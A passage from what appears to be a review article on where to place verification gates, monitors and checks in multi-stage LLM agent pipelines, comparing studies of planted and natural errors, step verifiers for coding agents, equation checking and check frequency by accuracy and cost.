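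This calculation leaves out an advantage of early correction. If a gate replaces Boeing's false cost figure before the analyst sees it, the analyst calculates the right growth rate. Replacing only that figure in the finished report leaves the growth rate and the sentence about cost pressures wrong, so an end gate would need to send the work back to the analyst.

The quality scores also need careful interpretation. The fall from 4.44 to 3.93 compares the end check with the handoff gates. But the end check did not change the reports, and they still scored 0.28 higher than the reports with no check, so variation between runs or in the scoring can produce differences of that size. Reports with handoff gates scored only 0.23 lower than those with no check. The scorer also judged internal consistency without access to the filings, so it gave no credit for correct figures. The gates probably still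 reduced quality somewhat, because corrections lost between stages left gaps in the text.

### What the gates could look up

The number checker in the detection experiment took its reference values from FinanceBench's correct answers, the passages that support them, and the researcher's output from before the program altered it. Singh and Pawar describe the gates as the same kind of number matcher with a slightly looser tolerance, but do not list the gates' reference values separately. If the gates used the same references, they had access to the original figures that the program had overwritten.

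A gate in a live system has no copy of the output from before the error. It could compare a figure with the company's filing, but would first have to find the right line for the right year, and that search can also fail. A live gate may therefore detect fewer of the same errors than the first gate did (75.4%).

Singh and Pawar also report a false positive rate of 0.4%, because only one of 266 interventions flagged a correct value. This is the share of interventions that were false alarms, not the false-reject rate, which would require knowing how many correct values the gates examined.

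### Why the third gate found so little

The three gates flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the planted errors. Singh and Pawar take the 10.7% as evidence that nearly 90% of errors are unrecoverable once the writer has put them into prose, and they advise against placing a gate at that point.

All three percentages are again shares of the full 346, even though the earlier gates had already removed many of the errors. The share of planted numbers still in the text makes it possible to recalculate them:

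| Gate after | Errors still in the text | Errors flagged | Share of remaining errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 335 | 261 | 78% |
| Analyst | 243 | 179 | 74% |
| Writer | 85 | 37 | 44% |

The third gate missed 309 of the 346 errors, but about 261 of those 309 were no longer in the text, assuming that every error the gate flagged was still there. The number checker's results are consistent with this. When no gate had run before it, it still found 65.0% of all planted errors in the writer's output and 67.1% in the reviewer's, so such a program can still detect wrong numbers in prose.

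The drop to 44% is real, but it is probably due more to the survivorship effect in Han's model, because the remaining errors include some that two nearly identical gates already missed.

The same effect undermines the formula that Singh and Pawar propose for predicting survival. They multiply the share of errors that each gate failed to flag, 24.6% × 48.3% × 89.3%, and get a predicted survival rate of 10.6%. This is valid only if each rate is measured on errors that escaped the earlier gates, but the second and third gates mostly flagged errors that the first had already found. All three together flagged 266 errors, five more than the first gate alone, so 23.1% escaped every gate. Only 16.2% survived to the end, because the agents also dropped figures for other reasons.

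The table suggests that the first gate accounted for only part of the reduction in errors. After that gate had flagged 261 errors, 243 of the wrong numbers were still in the analyst's text. The largest fall, from 243 to 85, came after the second gate. Without gates, the corresponding fall was from about 319 to 228. Perhaps the analyst often ignored the corrections and needed the second gate to repeat them, or quoted the wrong figure next to the right one and the writer then dropped the wrong one. Running the pipeline with only the first gate would show which explanation is right and would also directly test the advice to pay for that gate first.

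### Why the two studies rank the stages differently

The two findings are compatible because Ro and colleagues measured influence, whereas Singh and Pawar measured detectability and repair. An error in the last stage can do the most damage even if an error from the first stage is easiest to catch early.

The choice of errors largely determines how the gates rank. All of Singh and Pawar's errors were present before the first gate ran, so that gate had a chance to catch every one. If the program had altered the writer's figures instead, the first two gates would have caught nothing. Ro and colleagues spread their errors across all the stages, and their verifiers could revise an answer at the end.

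The studies also differ in the information available to later stages. The analyst, writer and reviewer did not have the filings, so they had no way to correct a false number. A stage that solves part of a maths or programming task can often work out the answer again from its context, which may be why errors in middle stages did so little damage in the workflows that Ro and colleagues tested.

*Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that supports this explanation. The pipeline solves arithmetic word problems in four stages: extracting the facts, setting up the calculation, computing the answer and formatting it. Normally, each stage after the first receives only the previous stage's output. The researchers planted a false step and a wrong value in the first stage's output, then gave the original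 problem to none, one, two or all three of the later stages. They used 120 problems and four small open models.

The table shows how much of its fault-free accuracy each pipeline kept after the fault:

| Model | Later stages don't see the problem | All later stages see it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 36.8% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.9% | 71.1% |
| Phi-4 | 23.0% | 70.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.7% | 95.7% |

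The researchers replaced some or all of the words in the problem with blanks to rule out the extra text itself as the cause. With every word blank, Qwen3-14B kept 22.1% of its accuracy, and the figure rose steadily as more words became visible. Passing on all earlier messages did not help, because they contained the error but not the original problem.

Nearly all the benefit came from showing the problem to the stage directly after the fault. For Qwen3-14B, this added about 60 tokens (word fragments) per problem, in a pipeline that used more than 900. That is far fewer than most gates that call a model would add, and it lets the stage repair the error as part of its normal work.

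Bu and colleagues also added an inspector, a model that reviews the stages' work. Accuracy was 36 to 61 points higher when the inspector could see the problem than when it could not (a "blind" inspector). With the two Qwen models, the blind inspector did not change the result on any problem. When there was no fault to find, the blind inspector lowered accuracy by 19 points with Phi-4 and 13 with Llama. Singh and Pawar's reviewer was blind in this sense, so its failure to stop the planted errors is weak evidence about late reviewers that have the sources.

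These results are narrow because the models were small and ran without extended reasoning, and the injected fault was always the same. The pipeline was also a poor design for the task, since Qwen3-14B solved 83.3% of the problems in a single call but only 56.7% in four stages with no fault injected. Showing the problem to later stages partly undoes the harm of splitting the task.

### Errors in what every stage reads

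Giving later stages the original material helps only if that material is right. Yu and colleagues injected errors into six workflows, including voting, debate and a simple sequence, that answered questions requiring facts from several documents. An error in one agent's input lowered average accuracy by about 2 to 4 points, depending on the model, while the same error in the input shared by all the agents lowered it by 16 to 27 points.

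Agents that read the same false statement can't correct one another, however the workflow connects them. A check on shared sources is therefore more valuable than a designer would guess from its position in the graph. In the table system, for example, a wrong value in the original table would mislead the generator, the selector and any judge that consults the table.

Yu and colleagues also tested where to make a single repair. They disabled the functions of selected agents and allowed each repair method to restore the original instructions of one agent at most. Their own method measures how much each agent's work has deteriorated, then subtracts the deterioration that the agents feeding it would explain:

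score of an agent = its own decline − sum of (weight × decline of each agent that feeds it).

The agent with the highest score gets the repair. This raised accuracy from about 17% with the functions disabled to 31%, close to the 32% of the intact workflows. It worked better than repairing a random agent, the last agent, or the agent whose output had changed most. An agent's output can change a lot just because its input did, so the agent with the largest change isn't necessarily the faulty one. In a separate test, choosing that agent was correct 43% of the time, and subtracting the inherited decline before choosing raised the figure to 77%.

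Repairing the last agent did worse in this test than its high influence might suggest, because new instructions for it don't restore a function that an earlier agent has lost. A verifier that solves the task afresh at the end could still help, so the test supports only the conclusion that repairs to an agent's instructions should go where the decline begins.

### Disturbances that change the route

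So far, each fault has changed what a pipeline writes while the stages stayed the same. In a pipeline with branches, a fault can also change which stages run. Nilayam and Nayak (2026), in *QUIVER*, measured both effects in two conversational systems that a company runs in production. They compare pairs of runs and calculate, for each connection between two stages,

sensitivity = average of (change in the later output / change in the earlier output).

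The measure of change depends on the type of output. For a category, for example, the distance is 1 if the category changes and 0 if it doesn't. A connection amplifies disturbances if its sensitivity is above 1 and dampens them if it is below 1. Multiplying the sensitivities along a path estimates the end-to-end effect. On the two paths the team checked, the product was within about 4% of the measured value.

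In one system, a rewriter rephrases the user's request, a search stage retrieves documents, a planner decides what to do next, and a composer writes the reply. The search stage's average sensitivity to rewording, measured as the change in its results relative to the change in wording, was 1.13, but the median was only 0.65. Most small rewordings had little effect on the search, while a few changed its results by up to seven times as much as the wording changed. Overall, the later stages absorbed most of a change in the rewriter, and only about 37% of it reached the composer.

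The route was less stable. Two runs on the same request took different routes in 12.9% of pairs, and this rose to 37.5% after the researchers swapped the rewriter's instructions for a variant. They tried the swap on 115 requests where the system was already close to a different decision, so the increase would probably be smaller for ordinary requests. Directly altering a setting that controls the route had a larger effect. Forcing the system to treat a web search as necessary changed the route in 75.9% of cases. Falsely marking the information as sufficient made the system skip retrieval, and changed the route in 63.4% of the cases where it had not already been marked that way.

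In the rewriter experiment, the planner's output often changed by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the change included a different category, which sent the run down another branch. A gate that measures how similar two plans are would pass such a change. Checking the fields that decide the route is safer, and a fixed rule can do this with little compute when the right value is known.

Sensitivity measures change, not error, since a different output may be better than the original. The figures can still help identify a stage where a gate isn't worthwhile. In the second production system, disturbances grew ninefold between one of the initial models and the reranker, which reorders search results, but the next stage absorbed most of them. Nilayam and Nayak report that removing the reranker made answers better and more consistent and reduced delay, though they give no figures for the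 improvement. A gate on the reranker would have spent money stabilising a stage the system didn't need.

The 12.9% occurred even though the team had set the models' randomness to zero and fixed the random seed. Ro and colleagues also set randomness to zero so that only the planted fault could change the answer, but this may not remove all variation. Bu and colleagues checked for such variation by repeating their runs with one model, and up to 4 of 120 answers changed between correct and incorrect. Researchers need such repeats before they can attribute a small difference to the fault.

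### Planted faults are easier to find than natural ones

*From Logs to Faults* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to compare planted and natural faults in the same pipelines. It used five open-source systems that answer questions from documents. In 1,500 runs with no planted faults, 37% had at least one faulty stage, and more than a third of those still gave the right answer. Of the 357 runs with a wrong answer, 71% had a fault before the stage that writes the answer. In this kind of system, a gate on the writing stage alone would often check work based on faulty input.

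The team also planted faults by changing the input or output of one stage during a run, and later stages absorbed many of them. The team then tested how well three tools could identify the faulty stages from the logs: RAGLog, which it built for this purpose, and the general coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The scores range from 0 to 1 and combine the share of faulty stages a tool finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

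| Tool | Planted faults | Natural faults |
|---|---|---|
| RAGLog | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Claude Code | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Codex | 0.82 | 0.52 |

Every tool did worse on natural faults, and the two coding agents missed more than half of the faulty stages. False-accept rates, like the correlation between gates, should therefore be measured on the pipeline's own errors. Planted errors can also mislead a designer choosing between verifiers, since these three tools perform almost equally well in the first column but very differently in the second.

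## Experiments on errors the models make themselves

Because planted errors are easier to catch than natural ones, gates also need tests on errors that models make themselves. Several recent experiments run the same tasks with different amounts of checking and compare the final results. Most use coding agents or models that solve maths problems, where a test suite or an answer key shows whether the result is right. The results conflict on whether a system should check every step, and differences in verifier reliability explain much of the conflict.

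### Comparing alternatives only when an action looks weak

A coding agent fixes a software issue through a series of actions, such as opening a file, changing code or running a test. One bad action can cost it many more. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, built a small model that judges each action before the agent carries it out:

1. The agent proposes an action, and the verifier gives it a score between 0 and 1.
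2. If the score reaches a threshold, such as 0.2, the agent carries out the action.
3. If the score is lower, the agent proposes alternatives, which makes three candidates in all.
4. The verifier predicts what each candidate would do to the code and how far it would advance the task, then scores it. The agent carries out the candidate with the highest score.

The verifier is a trained version of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. For the training data, the team took 500 successful runs by two much stronger models, had various models propose other actions at each step, and ran these actions to see what happened. GPT-5.6 then scored the actions. The most accurate version of the verifier writes a list of criteria for an action before scoring it.

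The main test used two agents, MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on all 500 issues in SWE-Bench Verified. Costs are given as multiples of the cost with no check.

| Method | MiniMax solved | Cost | DeepSeek solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 75.47% | 1.00 | 72.60% | 1.00 |
| Agent's own model picks one of three finished attempts | 75.85% | 3.50 | 74.30% | 4.19 |
| Agent's own model compares candidates at every step | 75.27% | 3.35 | 72.67% | 3.99 |
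| Untrained small model compares candidates at every step | 76.40% | 2.26 | 72.53% | 2.03 |
| Untrained small model, only after low scores | 76.93% | 1.20 | 73.60% | 1.17 |
| Trained small model, only after low scores | 77.20% | 1.09 | 74.27% | 1.13 |

The trained verifier called for alternatives at 3.4% of MiniMax's steps, or about 1.6 times per issue, and at 3.6% of DeepSeek's. The small model scores every action and only the comparison of alternatives is rare, although Zou and colleagues describe this as verifying 3.4% of steps. The cost figures exclude the cost of the small model, so they understate spending for users who have to pay for it.

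The gain on MiniMax is 1.73 percentage points, or about 9 issues out of 500. The unchecked agent's results varied by 1.40 points from run to run. The gain is about 1.8 standard errors on MiniMax and 2.5 on DeepSeek, assuming that every figure averages three runs, as the unchecked one does, and that the reported spreads are standard deviations. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

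The test on DeepSeek is cleaner because the team used a threshold of 0.2 without further tuning, and the verifier had not trained on that agent's actions. For MiniMax, the team chose each verifier's threshold on 202 of the same 500 issues, which it had picked because their outcomes varied more. Some of MiniMax's gain may therefore come from fitting the threshold to the test.

The two rows with the untrained model are the most informative about comparison frequency because they use the same verifier. Comparing candidates at every step reduced the share of issues solved by 0.5 points on MiniMax and 1.1 points on DeepSeek, and almost doubled the cost. The extra comparisons shortened the runs, but not by enough to offset their own cost.

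One of the trained variants did worse than the unchecked agent when it called for alternatives to compare at every step, solving 67.2% of the 202 issues against 68.5%. When it called for alternatives at only 0.5% of steps, it solved 72.3%. Zou and colleagues suspect that the training data explains this. The verifier was trained on candidates from different models, which differed clearly, and it may not reliably rank candidates from a single agent, which are often nearly identical.

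Dihan and Khan (2026) report a similar failure in *SWE-Shepherd*. They trained a model to reward signs of progress, such as opening relevant files and not repeating actions, and had an agent take the highest-scoring candidate at every step. The agent solved 51 of 100 issues, down from 57, and its average cost rose from 2.9 to 5.3 cents. The six-issue drop could be due to chance, but there was little reason to expect a gain because the scores barely distinguished solved issues (0.489 on average) from unsolved ones (0.482).

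Final-only checking also did poorly on MiniMax, because the judges were bad at choosing among finished attempts, not because they checked too late. Perfect selection among the three finished attempts would have solved 82.2% of the issues with MiniMax and 80.6% with DeepSeek. The real judges gained 0.4 of the 6.7 available percentage points on MiniMax and 1.7 of 8.0 on DeepSeek.

### Which phase of the work to check

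In a preliminary study, Zou and colleagues restricted the comparisons to one phase of the work at a time. MiniMax chose among five of its own candidates. Another model labelled the phases, including "closeout", in which the agent wraps up its work.

| Steps with a comparison | Issues solved | Share of steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Closeout | 76.6% | 4% | 1.29 |
| Validation | 76.4% | 33% | 1.97 |
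| Fixing | 76.2% | 9% | 1.35 |
| Exploration | 76.0% | 41% | 1.68 |
| Every fifth step | 75.0% | 21% | 1.39 |
| All steps | 76.0% | 100% | 2.32 |

Closeout comes first, which would fit the finding by Ro and colleagues that the last stage has the most influence. But every row except the first is a single run. Only 0.6 points, or three issues, separate the best phase from the worst, and even the 1.6 points between closeout and every fifth step are close to the variation between unchecked runs. The table therefore can't rank the phases. It does give a reason to try closeout first, since those comparisons cost little and there was no sign that they did worse than the others. (The costs leave out the labelling of phases.)

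Adding a gate can make the stage before it perform worse. In the same study, the agent solved only 69% to 70% of the issues when it knew that a verifier would choose among its proposals and had instructions to make them diverse. This drop is too large to attribute to chance so easily. The agent's behaviour changed most when it would normally move from exploring the code to fixing it.

### Equations checked as the model writes them

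Elimelech and colleagues run much more reliable algebra checks while a model writes. Their program picks out each completed equation and splits chains such as a = b = c into pairs. It skips definitions, and it skips equations whose two sides contain different symbols, because these often state a condition to solve. It then substitutes numbers for the remaining symbols and compares the two sides. This takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor while the model keeps writing.

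If the two sides differ, the program deletes everything the model wrote after the faulty step. It keeps the step and adds a sentence that marks it as wrong and gives the value of each side. The model has to find the correction itself. The program intervenes at most three times per question.

The team tested three open models on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, with five runs per problem:

| Model | Right without checks | Right with checks | Answers with an intervention | Gain among flagged answers |
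|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% | 10.2 points |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% | 6.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% | 6.0 points |

The gains of 1.4 to 5.6 points required 6% to 7% more tokens, nearly all of them to rework the faulty steps. The deletions wasted at most 16 tokens per answer on average.

To see where the gains came from, the researchers ran the same program over the finished answers from the unchecked runs and noted which ones it flagged. Accuracy rose among flagged answers and hardly changed among the rest. The overall gain is therefore roughly the share of flagged answers times the gain within that group. For Qwen3-30B, that is about 54% × 10.2 points, or 5.5 points.

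The program flagged many answers that would have been right anyway. Qwen3-30B got 37.6% of its unchecked answers wrong, and the program found a fault in at most 72% of any model's wrong answers. Wrong answers with a fault can therefore make up at most 27% of all Qwen3-30B's answers, about half the share that the program flagged. In the other half, either the model later corrected a real slip without help, or the program raised a false alarm, which can happen when an equation holds only under the problem's assumptions. The interruptions were still worthwhile on balance.

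The program found no fault in 28% to 78% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. It checks each equation in isolation, so it can't detect a misread problem, a bad method or a correct calculation from a false premise. It also misses mistakes in the written reasoning and in the equations it skips. In the table example from the first section, it would accept 560/250 − 1 = 1.24, because the arithmetic is right and only the totals are wrong.

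When the program flagged a wrong answer, the checked run reached the right one in 21% to 51% of cases. A second try without help would probably have corrected some of these. For Qwen3-30B, 82% of the gain came from problems it solved in one to three of four unchecked runs, and it improved little on problems it never solved in those runs. Like retries, the checks make a model more consistent on problems it can already solve some of the time.

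The experiment compared checks during writing with no checks. It did not test whether running the same program once on the finished solution would have worked as well.

### The same verifiers during the reasoning and after it

In *interwhen*, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) made that comparison on other tasks. At regular intervals, their system starts a copy of the model, which reads the reasoning so far and extracts facts that a program can check, such as the moves made in a maze. The original model keeps working during the check. If the check fails, the system deletes what the original model has written since the copy started and adds an explanation of the error. After too many failed corrections, the system gives no answer.

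In the comparison, one version checked the reasoning as it went along, and the other checked only the answer and sent it back if it was wrong. Both used the same verifiers and had up to four attempts.

| Task | Answer checked | Reasoning checked |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a path through a maze | 88.8% | 97.9% |
| Questions about positions on a map | 74.8% | 85.3% |
| Writing verified programs | 64.0% | 76.5% |

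Checking during the reasoning removed 81% of the remaining errors in the maze task, 42% in the map task and 35% in programming. This is the most direct evidence here for checking before the end.

Although both versions get the same number of attempts, they can get different amounts of feedback. The system allows up to five corrections within one attempt, while the other version gets feedback only after an attempt ends. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the feedback's timing from that of its quantity. The verifiers were also unusually dependable, because they were programs and the copied model extracted the wrong facts from only 0.04% of the maze states.

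### Checks written for each subtask

The experiments described so far used one verifier for the whole task. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a planning model write separate checks for every subtask in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*. Their system, VeriMAP, uses GPT-4.1 to divide a task into subtasks and write the checks for each output, either as Python tests or as instructions for a judge model. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, does the subtasks. An output must pass all its checks before the next subtask can use it. After three failed attempts at a subtask, the planner writes a new plan and the work starts again.

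The ablations remove these parts one at a time. "Generic checks" means a model judges whether the output fulfils the subtask's instructions, without criteria from the planner.

| Benchmark | No checks | Generic checks, one plan | Planner's checks, one plan | Planner's checks, new plans allowed | GPT-4.1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (document questions) | 67.0% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 78.2% | 68.4% |
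| BigCodeBench-Hard (programming) | 28.4% | 28.4% | 31.1% | 40.5% | 36.5% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 57.2% | 82.0% | 89.2% | 93.6% | 91.8% |
| Olympiads (competition maths) | 21.4% | 23.6% | 32.0% | 41.2% | 40.8% |

Both kinds of check run after every subtask, but the planner's checks beat the generic ones by 2 to 8 points. Some of this gain may come from better plans, since a planner that has to write tests may also divide the work more carefully.

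In the programming row, generic checks left accuracy at 28.4%, and allowing new plans did not change it. The reported error frequencies imply that the generic verifier accepted all 106 wrong programs among the 148 tasks, which explains why accuracy stayed the same. The planner's checks accepted only 34 wrong programs, but they also rejected 32 of the 60 correct ones.

How the pipeline responded to a rejection mattered about as much as the check itself. Allowing it to write a new plan added 3 to 9 points to the results with the planner's checks. On BigCodeBench-Hard, this added far more than the checks alone had.

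GPT-4.1 working alone with the same tools came within two points of VeriMAP on both maths benchmarks. Much of the checks' benefit there came from recovering accuracy lost by splitting the work up and giving it to a weaker model. With other planners, the pipeline sometimes did worse than the planner model working alone. Claude Sonnet 4 alone answered 84.4% of the document questions, compared with 79.0% for a pipeline it planned with generic checks and 64.6% for one with its own checks. On competition maths, by contrast, OpenAI's o3 scored 58.6% alone and 68.4% as VeriMAP's planner.

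Results on a fifth benchmark, HumanEval, are hard to interpret because the reported scores appear to be based on different numbers of tasks. Xu and colleagues report 93.92% for VeriMAP, which matches 139 of 148 tasks, and 90.24% for GPT-4.1 alone, which matches 148 of 164. None of the variants checked only the final result, so the study supports writing specific checks but doesn't show where to place them.

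### A monitor that adjusts its own interval

Coding agents have no fixed stages to put gates between, so a designer has to choose an interval between inspections. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adjusts that interval according to how the agent is doing. The monitor, GPT-5.2, first inspects the work at the fifth step, reading the recent actions and the next one proposed. If the agent is broadly on track, the monitor gives advice, lets the action go ahead and lengthens the interval by two steps, up to a limit of 20. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, the monitor discards the action, has the agent try again with guidance and resets the interval to five steps.

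The main test used 300 issues from SWE-bench Lite and an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without a monitor, the agent solved 17.0% of them. The next table compares Cadence's adaptive schedule with fixed intervals. The fixed-interval results for advice alone come from a simpler monitor.

| Inspection | Solved, advice only | Solved, advice or replacement | Inspections per issue (advice or replacement) |
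|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3 steps | 33.3% | 45.7% | 12.5 |
| Every 5 steps | 34.0% | 42.0% | 8.0 |
| Every 7 steps | 26.3% | 33.3% | 5.1 |
| Adaptive | 35.0% | 42.3% | 5.9 |

More frequent inspection helped here, particularly when the monitor could block an action. The adaptive schedule did as well as inspecting every five steps, with about a quarter fewer inspections and 15% fewer tokens. Its solve rate was also 9 points higher than that of inspecting every seven steps, which used almost as many inspections, so timing inspections by the agent's condition seems worthwhile.

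Inspecting every three steps used 15% more tokens than the adaptive schedule and solved ten more issues. That difference in issues solved is not statistically significant (p = 0.24), so it is unclear whether the adaptive schedule is less accurate. Slight changes to the settings also shift the results by several points. For example, lengthening the interval by four steps instead of two after each piece of advice lowered the score to 37.0%.

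The other ablation tested the monitor's two responses, advice and replacement, separately. With the adaptive schedule, advice alone solved 35.0% of issues and replacement alone solved 38.0%, compared with 42.3% for the two together. Two reviewers found 112 solved issues in which the monitor had corrected a mistake that would probably have made the attempt fail, and replacement was decisive in 88 of them. In one case, the monitor stopped the agent from submitting a change to the wrong one of two deletion routines.

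These gains depend heavily on the gap between the two models. With GPT-5.2 as the monitor, the improvement was 25.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 15.0 for Qwen3-Coder and 4.7 for GPT-5-mini. Wang and colleagues attribute the small gain for GPT-5-mini partly to its shorter runs, which leave fewer chances to intervene. But GPT-5.2's feedback also includes what to fix, so some of the improvement comes from a stronger model's help. The study doesn't show how much, because it didn't test GPT-5.2 alone on the issues.

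Inspecting at fixed intervals can also miss the end of a run. Of 284 failures the team analysed, 23 happened because the run finished before the first inspection was due. A gate on the final submission would cover these cases whatever the interval. In another 112, the monitor gave sound guidance but the agent only partly followed it, which no change in timing would fix.

### How many steps to leave between checks

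Researchers who study mathematical reasoning call the spacing of checks verification granularity. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies it in a search where a model writes several partial solutions, a trained scorer ranks them, and the model continues only from the best. The experiments varied the number of steps between rankings. Ranking after every step is known as beam search, while ranking once, when the solutions are finished, is best-of-N, a form of final-only checking.

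The best spacing between rankings depended on the generator. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ranking every third step reached about 88% on MATH-500, compared with 87.5% for ranking every step, and used a quarter of the computation. The weaker Llama-3.2-3B did best with a ranking at every step. Some rankings were redundant partly because scores changed slowly. More than half of the scores moved by less than 1% of the scale over two steps, so a ranking often repeated the previous one.

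Tuning the spacing on separate problems, for each difficulty level and budget, gave better results than either extreme. With 256 candidates per problem, the tuned spacing reached 90.4%, compared with 88.8% for ranking every step and 87.2% for ranking only finished solutions, and it used about 40% less computation. Most of this reduction came from dropping weak candidates before extending them, and less from calling the scorer less often.

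The evidence on how difficulty affects the best spacing is mixed. Within MATH-500, harder problems needed closer spacing. On AIME, a set of much harder competition problems, wider spacing tended to do better once the budget was large enough. Chen, Lu and colleagues suggest that the scorer may be less reliable on those problems, so frequent rankings discard good partial solutions. The models in this study are small and date from 2024, so the intervals are unlikely to carry over to current models.

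Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026), in *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, also report that step-level scoring suits hard problems. With 32 candidates, it beat final-only scoring on hard problems (63.1% to 55.4%) but lost on easy ones (87.4% to 89.7%). The paper deserves little weight because its text contradicts its own figures, stating that step-level scoring also won on easy problems with 32 candidates.

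### When more frequent checking helps

A simple model from Bhat and colleagues accounts for much of this disagreement. At each step, a run is either on track or off track. Without checks, a run that is on track goes wrong with probability δ, and one that is off track recovers with probability γ. Over a long run, the share of steps on track is γ/(γ + δ). If δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.20, that is 80%.

Now add a verifier with rates α and β at every step. Let f be the chance that a correction repairs a real error, and s the chance that a run stays on track after a false alarm. The two probabilities become

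staying on track = β(1 − δ) + (1 − β)s

getting back on track = (1 − α)f + αγ.

Suppose α = 0.30, f = 0.60 and s = 0.50. With β = 0.95, the share of time on track rises from 80% to 87%. With β = 0.70, it falls to 72%, although the verifier catches as many errors. The checks break even at a β of about 0.84. If a run can never recover by itself (γ = 0), the checks help in the long run whatever the false-alarm rate, provided they repair some errors.

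More frequent checking is therefore worthwhile when false alarms are rare or do little harm, and when the correction usually works. Code that tests equations or maze moves meets these conditions, so there is a good case for using it throughout the work. A model that ranks an agent's next actions often doesn't meet them, and in the experiments with coding agents, using one at every step added cost and little or no accuracy. Cadence is the exception among the model-based verifiers, probably because its monitor was much stronger than the agent it helped most.

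How often a verifier checks outputs matters less than how often it intervenes. Zou and colleagues' system scores every action but accepts about 97% of them without comparing alternatives. In the model's terms, a low threshold raises β but also raises α. A designer with an unreliable judge can likewise let it intervene only on the outputs it scores worst.

When checks are made more frequent, the main number to track is how many correct results they turn wrong. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) calls these changes harmful flips and warns that a verifier can cause them if it merely writes another fluent solution. It recommends recording whether each check found a concrete inconsistency and whether the final answer changed. If answers often change when no inconsistency was found, adding more checks of that kind is likely to make the system worse.

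## Tests of individual checks in systems that generate, select and write

The table system from the first section generates programs, selects one and writes a sentence. *DataSage* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with checks at all three stages. The system looks for findings in business data and uses GPT-4o in every role. For each question, it uses three prompts to produce three programs. One prompt has the model split the problem into parts, another has it plan the query in words first, and the third has it list likely mistakes before writing any code. A selector picks a program, one reviewer checks its code, another checks the chart it draws, and a fixer revises the program up to five times. A model then writes a finding from the output of each version. A revision can introduce new errors, so a final judge chooses among all the findings instead of taking the last one.

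The main ablation doesn't isolate any of these checks. On InsightBench, a benchmark of 100 business datasets, a model scores findings from 0 to 1 by comparing them with reference findings. Removing the three-program step lowered the score from 0.353 to 0.342, but this removed both the extra programs and the selector, so either could account for the loss. Removing the web search that supplies background knowledge lowered the score more, to 0.332.

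The team's analysis of errors in AgentPoirot, an earlier system for the same task, suggests why background knowledge matters. In one case, AgentPoirot found a sharp fall in sales in northern China in early February and attributed it to chance. The actual cause was the Spring Festival holiday. The code behind this finding may have been correct, in which case a gate on the code would have passed it.

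Other studies test one stage at a time. To show what a check contributes, an experiment has to keep the candidates fixed and change only the check. Several of these studies nearly do this.

### Error messages as a check on generated programs

The simplest gate on a generated program is the error-message loop described in the first section. *RePanda* (Chegini, Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) uses such a loop with a 7-billion-parameter model that turns a claim or question about a table into one line of code for pandas, a Python library for handling tables. The model gets up to four retries.

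| Task | Without the loop | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false claims (TabFact) | 78.0% | 84.1% |
| Claims from an unfamiliar dataset (WikiFact) | 74.4% | 84.7% |
| Questions (WikiTQ) | 67.6% | 75.1% |

The ablation removes the check and the repair together, so it doesn't measure their separate effects. This matters little here because crashes are easy to detect, and the benefit comes from repairing them. The gate also does almost no harm, because a crashed program has no correct answer that a repair could make wrong.

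*Reasoning by Commented Code for Table Question Answering* reports that its programs beat RePanda on WikiTQ by 70.9% to 67.6%, but 67.6% is RePanda's score without the loop. With the loop, RePanda scored higher than those programs, though the two papers may match answers to the answer key differently.

This gate misses wrong answers from programs that run, as with the 124%. While building RePanda's training data, Chegini and colleagues could compare each result with a known answer. A larger model's queries were right for 79% of the claims at first. Showing the model the right answer after a wrong result raised this to 91%, and fixing crashes raised it to 96%. A live system has no known answers, so it can't make the first repair, which gave the larger gain. Even the 91% overstates the share of correct queries, because a query that returns only true or false can match the known answer for the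 wrong reason.

McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, shows which errors a model can repair from an error message. The study used small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on two sets of Python problems (HumanEval and MBPP). After each attempt, a program runs the benchmark's tests and gives any error to a refiner model, which gets up to three tries. With this loop, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters went from 46.7% to 57.3% on HumanEval and from 59.9% to 67.0% on MBPP. The share of errors that the refiners fixed depended heavily on the type, with some variation between systems:

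| Error | Fixed on HumanEval | Fixed on MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined name | 50–67% | 25–55% |
| Invalid syntax (few cases) | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong data type | 33–67% | 22–67% |
| Failed test (usually a wrong result) | 4–24% | 7–35% |

A message about an undefined name tells the refiner what to change and where. "Expected 5, got 3" only describes the symptom.

This loop uses the same tests that determine the final score, so the gate's verdicts are always correct (α = 0, β = 1). These figures therefore measure how well small models repair a program after a correct verdict, and a live system would probably do worse.

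McAndrews also ran the refiner without letting a passing program stop the loop. With a small Qwen model as the generator and Llama as the refiner, the first attempts solved 69 of the 164 HumanEval problems. Stopping at the first passing program raised this to 99. Without stopping, the refiner broke 43 of the 69 correct programs, and the reported changes add up to a final score of 34. Both versions used the same models, so the comparison isolates the gate, and most of the gate's benefit came from leaving correct programs unchanged. A model trained for code broke only 19 of 132 correct programs when refining its own work. These are single runs. Five-run averages for the same systems were 5 to 8 problems lower, which is too small a gap to explain a difference of 65 problems.

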